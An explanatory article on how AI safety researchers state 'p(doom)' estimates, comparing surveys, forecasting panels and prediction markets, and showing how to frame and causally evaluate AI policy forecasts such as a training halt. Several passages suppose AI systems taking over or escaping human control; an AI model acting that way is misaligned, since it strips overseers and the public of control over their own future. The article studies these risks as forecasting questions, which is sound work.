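# Forecasting high-variance AI policy decisions: how safety researchers express doom and how to calibrate it

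## Doom estimates, calibration and high-variance decisions: the basic ideas

Many artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers think the technology could turn out very well or very badly, and some think the same of individual political decisions about it, such as a pause in development, a licensing law or an international agreement. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who founded the Mila institute in Quebec, expressed the view about the technology as a whole to a Canadian parliamentary committee on 26 September 2024, during a study of disinformation (House of Commons, 2024). He said that nobody has a crystal ball and that researchers disagree, but that some scenarios are "incredibly, fantastically good, and others are terrible" (openparliament.ca).

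Bengio was talking about AI as a whole, gave no probabilities, and allowed for "many things in between". Turning a remark like his into a testable forecast about one law requires a few ideas from probability and some care with the slang term "doom".

### Where p(doom) comes from

P(doom) is slang for a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. A Boston programmer seems to have been the first to use the term, in 2009, according to a 2023 New York Times article whose account the French-language Canadian newspaper L'Express repeats. In a comment on LessWrong, a forum whose members like to put explicit probabilities on their beliefs, he wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), and he suspected that attention-seeking was part of the reason. He used the term for the end of the world from any cause.

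L'Express credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, with popularising the term p(doom). Yudkowsky himself dislikes it. The LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces a thread in which he complains that he spent two decades telling people to stop swapping made-up AI arrival dates at parties, and that they then invented p(doom) and swapped that instead.

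For about fourteen years, the term was used mostly by LessWrong readers and AI researchers. In 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton left Google with a warning about the technology, and journalists began asking well-known researchers for their estimates. The term reached the general public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a post accusing the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend), publicly backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans "within the next decade" at over 10%. Two weeks later, the columnist Tim Harford called p(doom) "suddenly mainstream" in the Financial Times.

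### What the number has to fix

A p(doom) is a probability of something, by some date, on some supposition. People usually leave out at least one of the three.

People who give a p(doom) don't all mean the same outcome. Axios set Hubinger's figure beside Hinton's 10–20% and the 25% of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as if all three had answered the same question. Hinton was estimating the chance of extinction, while Amodei was estimating the chance of things going "really, really badly", which includes many outcomes that people would survive. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *taboo p doom* describes two people with the same p(doom), one of whom expects machines to take humans apart for their atoms, while the other expects a slow loss of power in which nobody dies and everyone may live rather well. They would plausibly want different policies. In Shapira's interview *There's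 ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, the technology commentator Prakash Narayanan gives a 5% chance that by 2050 people will have replaced every human body with a silicon substitute. He puts his p(doom) for the same date at "literally zero", though many people would count that replacement as doom.

Deadlines can get lost when estimates are retold. Hubinger's ten-year estimate runs to September 2036. Coxon had written "by the end of the decade", as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him, and within days retellings had confused the two statements. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger correctly but a few lines later restates his estimate as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". L'Express keeps the ten years but attributes the estimate to Coxon. If the risk were equal in every year, 10% over ten years would be about 1% a year, or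 roughly 4% by the end of 2030, so the restated claim more than doubles the risk by that date.

The supposition behind a doom estimate is the part people most easily leave out. *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) lists several questions that people call p(doom), including the chance that AI kills everyone within five to ten years and the chance that everyone dies shortly after someone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 25% chance that somebody builds superintelligence by 2040, and a 40% chance of catastrophe if they do. Ignoring other routes to catastrophe, she can hold the same beliefs and truthfully answer 40% if the question supposes that superintelligence is built by 2040, or 10% (0.25 × 0.40) if it doesn't.

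Policymakers need to know the chance of catastrophe if people take a particular action. Yudkowsky's first complaint in his thread is that "you want action-conditional doom", whereas an overall p(doom) averages over the worlds where people take the action and the worlds where they don't. Somebody who says 20% might believe that a certain treaty has an even chance of being signed and would cut the risk from 30% to 10%. Or they might believe that the treaty makes no difference. The 20% is therefore close to useless to a legislator deciding whether to vote for the treaty.

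The LessWrong post suggests giving a separate estimate of the chance of doom if people build superintelligence soon with present techniques. A commenter objected that nobody will build it with present techniques, so the estimate could greatly overstate the risk, and that others would then quote it as a forecast of what will happen. That seems right, and it applies to most conditional estimates, which are only safe to repeat with the condition attached.

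### Feeling and probability

A person's sense of doom (how hopeless or alarmed they feel about AI) is distinct from their credence (the probability they assign to a claim). Someone who gives catastrophe a 10% chance can despair, perhaps because the idea is new to them or because they see nothing they can do, while someone who gives it 50% can be calm because they have lived with the thought for ten years and like their work. Some people who find a catastrophe before 2030 plausible report that they mostly feel like relaxing, though an alarming announcement occasionally jolts them out of it.

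Axios noticed a version of this gap in September 2026. People in AI labs can use a 10% p(doom) as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented, but the public heard it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety give one-in-ten odds of catastrophe for the next generation of aircraft. The public's alarm was reasonable, because how much alarm a risk deserves depends on the stakes as well as the probability, and this risk threatens everyone. But that alarm isn't evidence for a higher probability.

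The reverse does more harm to forecasts: people can use a number to express a mood or group membership. King thinks many people now state a high p(doom) to signal that they belong to a group, though he labels his essay speculation informed by arguing on Twitter. Yudkowsky compares the number's social role to that of an astrological sign. If they are even partly right, a listener can learn something about a speaker's friends, as well as the speaker's beliefs, from a stated p(doom).

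An old way to find someone's underlying credence is to have them compare two lottery tickets. One pays £100 if the claim comes true, and the other pays £100 if a wheel that is 30% red stops on red. A person who would rather hold the first ticket has a credence above 30%, however they feel about the claim. This works for a claim like "the legislature passes the law by June", but not for extinction, since nobody would be alive to collect. Forecasters therefore have to practise on more ordinary claims and hope that the skill carries over. Someone without that practice probably does better to give a range. The LessWrong post likewise advises claiming no more precision than you have shown you can support.

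### Mean, variance and two peaks

Suppose a forecaster uses a scale from 0 (disaster) to 100 (the best anyone hopes for) to score the state of the world ten years after a policy. Here are forecasts for three invented policies, with every listed result equally likely.

| Policy | Possible results | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 45, 55 | 50 | 25 | 5 |
| Flat | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50 | 800 | 28 |
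| Two-peaked | 10, 90 | 50 | 1,600 | 40 |

The mean is the average result, with each value weighted by its probability. The variance measures spread as the average squared distance of the results from the mean. For the two-peaked policy, both results lie 40 points from the mean, so the variance is 40² = 1,600. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it is in the same units as the results.

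All three policies have a mean of 50, but that number is badly misleading for the third, where a forecaster who reports "about 50" has named a result they are certain will not occur. A two-peaked (or bimodal) forecast puts most of its probability on two separated ranges, so no single number describes it well. The flat policy shows that a wide spread doesn't require two peaks. Bengio's testimony, which mentions many outcomes between the extremes, would fit the flat row about as well as the two-peaked one.

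A high-variance decision is one that could turn out much better or much worse than the alternative. If the future could go very well or very badly whether or not a law passes, the outcome is very uncertain, but the law may have little effect on it. Axios reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence. Someone might reasonably think that a ban could remove the largest danger, but could also push the work towards less careful developers and leave everyone worse off than with no ban. That person regards the ban as a high-variance decision. Someone who expects companies to ignore the ban expects very little variance from it, even if they are very frightened of AI.

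### Calibration belongs to a set of forecasts

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims she gives a 70% chance come true. The definition only makes sense for a collection of claims. If she gives a single event a 30% chance, the outcome can't show whether she was right, because events with a 30% chance happen three times in ten.

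The event does provide weak evidence. If a rival had said 60%, twice her figure, an onlooker should double the odds they give his view relative to hers, but a couple of results the other way would cancel that shift. A single event can refute a forecast only if the forecast was 0% or 100%, so it could refute Narayanan's "literally zero" but not a forecast of 1%.

People judge each other on single forecasts. In *On being wrong about AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes how people worried about AI doom ridiculed him on Twitter for a 2009 podcast. He had said that he knew of no principle ruling out superhuman AI and that he was radically uncertain how long it would take. That forecast excluded almost nothing, so fast progress afterwards could hardly refute it. Someone who had put more weight on early dates could deserve more credit, which is a fair criticism of Aaronson but a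 milder one than saying he was wrong.

Checking someone's calibration takes more forecasts than most people have on record. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes ten unrelated claims at 30%, exactly three will come true only about 27% of the time, and anything from one to five is unremarkable. With a hundred such claims, the count will usually land between 21 and 39, which is narrow enough to identify someone whose 30% claims come true half the time. Forecasts about AI are also seldom unrelated. If progress is faster than expected, a dozen of them may fail together, and they then provide closer to one or two forecasts' worth of evidence.

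A forecaster can be well calibrated without being informative. If 30% of the claims in a field come true, someone who answers 30% to every question is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which claims are more likely. This is one reason forecasters also use scoring rules that reward distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

### Why one policy decision is hard to forecast

A decision about an AI law happens only once, which falls far short of the many comparable cases that calibration needs. Forecasters can compare it with other laws and treaties, such as those on drugs, aircraft or nuclear material, but the list is short and people will disagree about what belongs on it.

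We also can't observe what would have happened under a different decision. Suppose a legislature passes a licensing law and no catastrophe follows. The law may have prevented one, or there may have been no danger to prevent, and we would see the same outcome in both cases. A commenter on King's essay made the general point that "we can't test under conditions that don't actually obtain". Even a hundred forecasts don't solve this problem, because a forecaster could be excellent at predicting what happens after laws pass without ever being tested on what difference the laws made.

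Checking a forecast also requires waiting. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has long studied how well experts predict, had a remedy for vague forecasts. As Harford summarises it, forecasters should tie the forecast to an objective measure, then set a deadline and wait. Harford observes that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is the death of all humans. If the catastrophe happens, nobody is left to score the forecast, so extinction forecasts can only be scored in a world where extinction has not happened. Outcomes short of extinction avoid that problem, but they may still be decades away, long after the vote.

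Tetlock is now part of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project that tries to avoid the wait by also asking about smaller disasters. AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI causes losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. People could observe and count the smaller disasters, and Harford thinks we might well learn something from them about the larger risks. How much we can learn depends on whether small and very large AI disasters have the same causes, which researchers also disagree about.

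## What AI safety researchers say about the chance of catastrophe

In February 2026, 59 leading figures in AI safety and related fields each estimated the probability that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. Their median estimate was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Other groups have given much lower estimates to questions that sound similar.

| Who answered | When | What they gave a probability of | Median |
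|---|---|---|---|
| 59 safety leaders | February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| About 1,500 machine-learning researchers | December 2024 | AI causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 10% |
| Experts on a forecasting panel | May and June 2026 | AI killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
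| AI experts in a forecasting tournament | June to October 2022 | AI causing human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | June to October 2022 | AI causing human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

Superforecasters are generalists with an excellent record on short-run questions. Only the superforecasters and the tournament's AI experts answered the same question, so most differences between the medians reflect what people were asked as well as how worried they were.

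### The safety leaders

All 59 respondents were about to attend the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on threats to human survival, and had agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. The most common answers were in the twenties, but a second cluster answered 50% or more, including nine people who said 70% or more.

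The question didn't mention AI, and one respondent wrote that most of their probability came from the knock-on effects of technology, such as nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Respondents also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment was much more likely, but added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even with no present-day humans around. The 25% is therefore not an estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone, and several respondents would give a much lower figure for that.

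A critic objected that the organisers invited people partly because they shared certain views, gave them memos by that group's best-known members, and then presented the poll as the opinion of the field's leaders. He guessed that the group represents about 30% of thinking on the subject. A defender of the survey accepted that an event about existential risk attracts a particular kind of person, but doubted that the memos had much influence, since many attendees had probably answered before reading them.

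The memos matter more for the survey's questions about where to spend money and effort than for the 25% figure. Selection bias is a bigger problem. People who think the risk is 1% mostly find other work, and those who care about AI's present-day harms tend to call themselves AI ethicists and go to different meetings. The survey is decent evidence of what people committed to AI safety believe, but they committed to it partly because they already thought the risk was high.

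### Machine-learning researchers

A survey of people who build AI systems avoids that problem, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run such a survey four times, most recently in December 2024, and published the latest results in September 2026. The group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after the group removed those it had invited by mistake. Of those who answered a question about extinction or disempowerment, 51% gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The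 commentator Richard Hanania gives the quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%, so a quarter of the researchers put the chance at 1% or less.

The mean was 18%, well above the median, because a minority gave very high answers. For a reader who trusts all the researchers equally and wants a single probability, the mean is probably the best choice, since averaging is the simplest way to combine their forecasts. The median better describes the typical researcher.

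AI Impacts' *FAQ* addresses whether worried people replied more often in the 2023 round, which used nearly the same method. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit because of the questions on extinction. Researchers who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had a median of 5%, the same as everyone else. This is good evidence that committed safety researchers didn't produce the result, but it doesn't show what the people who ignored every email would have said.

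The more serious limitations are age and coverage. The 2024 answers were 21 months old when they were published. AI Impacts also thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies, who raised the alarm in September 2026, are probably under-represented because those companies publish less than they used to.

The survey also shows that a researcher's doom estimate is a poor guide to their politics. Asked what pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% of the researchers chose faster than now, 29% chose the current pace and 34% chose slower. About half of the researchers put the chance of disaster at 10% or more, which is a larger share than chose slower, so some of them must have preferred the current pace or a faster one.

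Chatbots' answers fall in a misleadingly narrow range. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put AI Impacts' general question to 241 language models. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for human researchers in 2023. Surveys, experts or forecasters were mentioned in 18% of the models' explanations, and Kauk thinks the answers probably repeat what people have written, including published polls. The models' agreement shouldn't count as further evidence for 10%.

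### Forecasting panels

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) defines catastrophe more precisely. In its ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, a catastrophe meant AI directly causing the deaths, within a five-year period, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the forecasts under two scenarios. If progress to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert gives such a catastrophe a 0.08% chance by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%.

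The last of these looks like AI Impacts' median, but the two refer to quite different events. Only AI Impacts counts a gradual loss of control in which nobody dies, and only LEAP counts an engineered pandemic that kills a billion people but from which humanity recovers.

Estimates are much higher under a milder definition of catastrophe. The same experts gave a 62% chance that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by the end of 2050. The superforecasters on the panel said 70%, and the public said 35%.

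*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also sets a fairly low bar for catastrophe. Its 272 experts answered in three rounds in late 2025 and judged that, under business as usual, 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had over a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Examples of such an outcome were over a million deaths or over $100 billion in financial losses. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and five such years would exceed $100 billion. The study's percentages are not directly comparable to Hubinger's 10%, which is for the death of everybody, because a large financial loss can count as catastrophic in the study.

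Some of the panel's optimism also depends on governments acting. Some LEAP forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity, and the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. A commenter on Hanania's essay pointed out that we can't conclude regulation is unnecessary because forecasters aren't very worried, since they may be predicting that regulation will happen.

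In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent months writing out their reasons and trying to persuade one another. At the end, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction was still about eight times the superforecasters'. The tournament ended just before ChatGPT came out, so it is mainly of historical interest.

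People have used this gap to argue that AI experts are alarmists or that superforecasters don't understand AI, and both arguments have some support. Of the tournament's experts, 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, where AI risk is a favourite subject, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. On the other side, one participant reported that many superforecasters suspected recent AI progress was just more of the hype that had disappointed people before. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction more than quadrupled when they assumed very powerful AI would arrive by 2070, so part of the dispute was about whether such AI would exist at all. Neither group had a track record on questions that run to 2100.

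### Individual statements in autumn 2026

The individual estimates of September 2026 drew far more attention than any survey, but they are harder to compare. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that Hubinger's estimate of over 10% within a decade was his own and not Anthropic's. He also said that today's models pose a low risk, so nearly all of his estimate concerns systems that don't exist yet.

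Hinton said on the BBC's Newsnight that putting the risk of human extinction from AI at 10% over ten years "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate". He added that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported this as a statement that there is a 10% chance, which is a stronger claim, since a person can consistently think that 5%, 10% and 20% are all reasonable. Hinton was also endorsing a figure that Hubinger had just made famous, so anyone who treats the two men as having arrived at 10% independently may be counting one estimate twice.

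Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Irving gave no deadline, and Williams's figure applies only if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. Someone who agreed with Williams but expected regulation or a slowdown to happen and to work could therefore give a far lower overall estimate.

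Whether a forecast is about takeover or extinction can make a similar difference. One safety researcher puts the chance that AI takes over within ten years at about 35%, and mostly agrees with a colleague who thinks a takeover would lead to human extinction about a quarter of the time. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 9% chance of a takeover within ten years that eventually leads to extinction. The chance of extinction within those ten years is lower, because the colleague's estimate includes extinction up to 300 years after the takeover.

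Others gave no number. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he now saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). One reader might take that to mean 2% and another 30%. This wording may still be more honest than a number for someone who has no settled figure, but nobody will be able to score it as a forecast.

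Sceptics have mostly answered with arguments rather than estimates. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* sets out their case that earlier predictions of doom mostly failed because people noticed problems and fixed them, and that even a very strong AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world. Some cynics add that the big companies talk up the danger to attract regulation that would keep out competitors. This might explain what some executives say, but it is a poor explanation of why Coxon resigned.

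The statements are also a skewed sample of opinion inside the laboratories. An employee who thinks the chance of extinction is 1% has little reason to post about it, and few newspapers would report such a post.

### How wording and format move the answers

The largest wording effect appeared when the organisers of the 2022 tournament surveyed a sample of the general public. Respondents who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. Others saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000.

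The organisers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. Percentages might raise answers, because 1% feels like the smallest possible answer, while the lightning example might lower them.

AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its own results. A researcher who believes the chance is 0.0001% but feels obliged to give a whole number would presumably write 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why they would write 5%. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject also give similar or slightly higher numbers than those who haven't, whereas one would expect more thought to lower inflated answers. These arguments seem to defend the survey of researchers well, but many members of the public probably had no settled probability in mind, whichever format they were given.

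The researchers' answers are not fully consistent. AI Impacts gives different versions of its extinction question to randomly chosen groups. In 2023, the median estimate was 5% that AI advances would cause human extinction or similar disempowerment, but 10% that human inability to control AI would cause it. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Naming a specific route to disaster may make it easier to imagine.

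Their dates for powerful AI depend much more on how the question is worded. In the 2024 round, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the answer was 2098. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, and AI Impacts says it doesn't know why the gap is so large.

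Portfolio mentions a separate study that asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk. This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts survey, since someone can give a disaster a 10% chance and still spend more time worrying about misinformation. But an advocate could make researchers sound terrified or indifferent by choosing which study to cite.

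The 2023 survey asked about human extinction or permanent disempowerment, but according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines were all variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, says there is some evidence that respondents put only a small part of their probability on literal extinction.

Several of these problems can occur together. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote with Yudkowsky. They adapted AI Impacts' general question, told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", and offered seven ranges as answers. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median rose from 50% to 70%. The audience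 had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and the added assumption probably raised their answers further. The 20-point jump is largely due to the ranges, because the median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the next one up. The mean rose by only about six points, and 61% of people didn't change their answer.

Ranges can also inflate an average. An informal poll in an AI safety channel at NeurIPS 2023, a large machine-learning conference, produced an average p(doom) of 32% from 58 responses. The person who calculated the average explained on Manifold, a play-money prediction site, that about half of the respondents had chosen the range 0–20%, which he had counted as 10%. If they all meant something close to zero, the average would be about 27%.

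LEAP's first survey, in 2025, described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each one at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would choose rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute at first misreported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

But a share of votes isn't a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win. Similarly, a panellist could be certain that progress will be moderate, expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid anyway, and answer 23%. One of the report's authors defended the approach, arguing that asking people to predict the panel's verdict makes it possible to reward good answers to a vague question. After further criticism, the institute reworded the report in December 2025 to say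 that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

The natural way to get a single figure from Wave 9 is to weight the 2% and the 10% by the chances of slow and rapid progress, with another estimate for the moderate case. The 2025 answers don't include those chances.

### Betting on future estimates

A few people have tried to forecast researchers' estimates. In Manifold's market *What will be the average P(doom) of AI researchers in 2025?*, traders bet on the average, weighted by sample size, of all sound surveys conducted that year that asked specifically about extinction caused by AI. In January 2026, the market price implied an expected average of 19%.

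The market's creator had described the existing figure as 5–10%, and a commenter pointed out that those were medians. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, the median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% but the mean was 14%, so a trader who relied on the description could have been wrong by a factor of two or more. The creator decided in January 2026 to use the mean. By then they had surveyed 21 people at ICLR 2025, another machine-learning conference, and found a mean of 18.7% and a median of 10%. They said they would resolve the market on that result unless someone brought them another survey within a few weeks.

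Twenty-one people is a very small sample. If their views vary as much as those of AI Impacts' respondents, whose standard deviation in 2023 was 23 points, the mean of 21 randomly chosen researchers will typically be about five points away from the true mean. The market price was very close to the survey result, but the creator had already posted the result by then, so the match is little evidence of the traders' foresight.

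Manifold's *What will be the P(doom) of these individuals* takes bets on what ten well-known people will say after a Manifold market has put the chance of superintelligence within a year above 50% for most of a month. Prices in one copy ran from 95% for Yudkowsky to 20% for Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, with Hinton, Bengio and Amodei all at 41%. Hinton's price is far above the 10% he called reasonable, but the two don't conflict, because the bets are about what he would say if superintelligence looked close, and he might well be more worried then. The rules also allow the creator to translate words into numbers, with "a tossup" as 50% and "a small but significant risk" as 10%, so small differences in wording may decide some of these bets.

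Another Manifold market, *What will be the median p(doom) of AI researchers*, is about researchers' median p(doom) after AI becomes better at AI research than the average human researcher. Traders gave a 67% chance that the median will be above 10% and a 25% chance that it will be above 20%, which leaves a 42% chance that it will be above 10% but no higher than 20%. Since people like round numbers, and the median in December 2024 was exactly 10%, the outcome could easily depend on whether the middle researcher writes 10% or 11%.

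## Defining the decision, the alternative and the outcome

A legislator voting on a bill has to compare what would happen if it passes with what would happen if it fails. Someone advising her usually starts with a question like "would a pause be good?" and has to turn it into one that a forecaster can answer and others can later check.

### From a slogan to a question

A forecasting question about a policy needs six parts: the exact action, who takes it, when they take it, what happens if they don't, the outcome that counts, and the deadline. The example below gives all six for a hypothetical emergency halt to AI training.

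| Part | Loose version | Version that someone could forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Act | A pause | An order to stop, for 12 months, every training run above 10²⁷ arithmetic operations |
| Who acts | "We" | The US president |
| Date | Soon | Between 1 January and 30 June 2027 |
| Alternative | Nothing changes | No such order in those six months, with companies and other governments free to respond as they like |
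| Outcome | Things go badly | AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years |
| Deadline | Eventually | 31 December 2040 |

The forecaster then gives two probabilities of that outcome by that deadline, one with the order and one without it.

Most later arguments about a forecast's outcome are over near misses. A court might suspend the president's order nine days after it is issued, or the order might exempt military laboratories. The forecaster should decide in advance whether such cases count. A good check is to show the draft to someone who disagrees with the forecaster about AI and ask them to invent a result that the two would classify differently.

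A policy's effect depends on who adopts it and when. An American order doesn't bind a laboratory in China, so the same text signed by both governments is a different policy. A halt in 2027 might come before there is anything dangerous to stop, and by 2032 somebody might already have stolen the model the halt was meant to contain.

People most often forget to define the alternative. When a bill fails, things rarely stay as they are. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 12% if no law ever passes and 8% if this bill does. If the bill fails, there is an even chance that a similar law passes a year later and cuts the risk to 9%. The risk without the bill is then the average of 12% and 9%, or 10.5%, so the bill lowers the risk by 2.5 percentage points rather than 4.

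The name of an outcome can mislead even when its definition is precise. In 2023 Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, ran a workshop on AI policy with the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. Participants gave an 80% chance of a "moderate AI catastrophe" by 2030, but the definition only required a disaster that led at least one senior official from a permanent member of the UN Security Council to express public concern. They gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030.

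The choice of deadline matters especially for a pause, because a pause mainly gives people more time. If the pause delays a catastrophe from late 2040 to late 2041, a forecaster with a 2040 deadline will record the catastrophe as prevented. Asking the same question with a 2050 deadline would show how much of the benefit is only delay. Some delay may still be worth having, since people can use the extra year to make the technology safer, but a legislator should know how much of the expected benefit is delay and how much is prevention.

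These two forecasts don't settle whether the halt would be good. The halt might also delay new medicines or let a rival country take the lead, and each of those outcomes needs its own pair of forecasts. How much each outcome matters is a question about values, which forecasters have no special skill in answering.

### One word for several acts

The Metaculus workshop shows how many different measures the word "pause" can cover. Its report mentions an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that called for a six-month pause on leading AI development. One of the workshop's four scenarios for 2030, "The Pause Perdures", described a lasting limit, enforced by laws and institutions, under which no AI system was significantly more capable than GPT-4. In the participants' story of how this came about, a treaty banned training runs above roughly 10²⁸ operations. One forecasting question was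 whether three of the largest AI companies would jointly commit to constrain development or deployment before 2027, and the median answer was 50%.

These acts could easily have different effects. During a six-month pause, companies could buy chips and prepare data, then start a larger training run than the one they had postponed. A joint commitment is very easy to announce, and companies under pressure might quietly abandon it. The treaty in the story would do far more, because governments would track chips centrally and could shut them down remotely. It would also concentrate much power in whoever controlled the shutdowns, and if the treaty collapsed after ten years, developers might use a decade of better methods all at once.

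A person could reasonably think the letter pointless, the joint commitment mildly useful and the treaty either very good or very bad. If a pollster asks them how likely "a pause" is to reduce the risk, their answer will depend on which of the three they think of. Two people who disagree about the answer may still agree about each act.

The treaty story also assumes that China is at least five years behind in language models and complies because access to AI chips depends on joining. A forecaster who thinks China is six months behind should expect a different result from the same treaty text.

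In the story, governments agree to the treaty only after terrorists use a language model to blackmail politicians in five countries. So a forecaster who hears that such a treaty exists would learn both that training runs are now limited and that something has probably gone wrong. Precise definitions don't solve the problem this creates for policy forecasts.

### Why a useful halt can look harmful

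A conditional forecast is the probability of an outcome if some other event happens. The causal effect of a decision is the difference the decision itself makes, holding everything else as it was at the time. People easily mistake a gap between two conditional forecasts for a causal effect.

This version of the emergency halt example uses invented numbers. Nobody yet knows whether the next models will be hard to control, but the forecaster gives a 30% chance that they will be. The government will learn more before it decides. There is an 80% chance that it orders the halt if the models prove hard to control, and a 20% chance if they don't. The halt lowers the risk of catastrophe in both cases, from 30% to 24% if the models are hard to control and from 4% to 2% if they are easy to control.

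Now imagine 10,000 futures that match these beliefs.

| Models | Government's choice | Futures | Risk of catastrophe | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to control | Halt | 2,400 | 24% | 576 |
| Hard to control | No halt | 600 | 30% | 180 |
| Easy to control | Halt | 1,400 | 2% | 28 |
| Easy to control | No halt | 5,600 | 4% | 224 |

The government orders a halt in 3,800 futures, and 604 of them (15.9%) end in catastrophe. In the other 6,200, it orders no halt, and 404 (6.5%) end in catastrophe. Both conditional forecasts are correct. A legislator who compared them would conclude that the halt more than doubles the risk.

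The government mostly orders the halt when models are already hard to control, which they are in 63% of the futures with a halt but only about 10% of those without one. Comparing the two forecasts therefore means comparing a halt in mostly dangerous futures with no halt in mostly safe ones.

To find the causal effect, the forecaster has to keep the same mix of futures and change only the decision. If the government imposed the halt in all 10,000 futures, 3,000 would have a 24% risk and 7,000 a 2% risk, which gives 720 + 140 = 860 catastrophes, or 8.6%. If it never imposed the halt, there would be 900 + 280 = 1,180 catastrophes, or 11.8%. The halt therefore lowers the risk by 3.2 percentage points.

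Statisticians write the first kind of quantity as P(catastrophe | halt) and the second as P(catastrophe | do(halt)), where "do" means that somebody brings the halt about regardless of the circumstances. The arithmetic differs only in the weights:

- P(catastrophe | halt) = 0.63 × 24% + 0.37 × 2% = 15.9%
- P(catastrophe | do(halt)) = 0.30 × 24% + 0.70 × 2% = 8.6%

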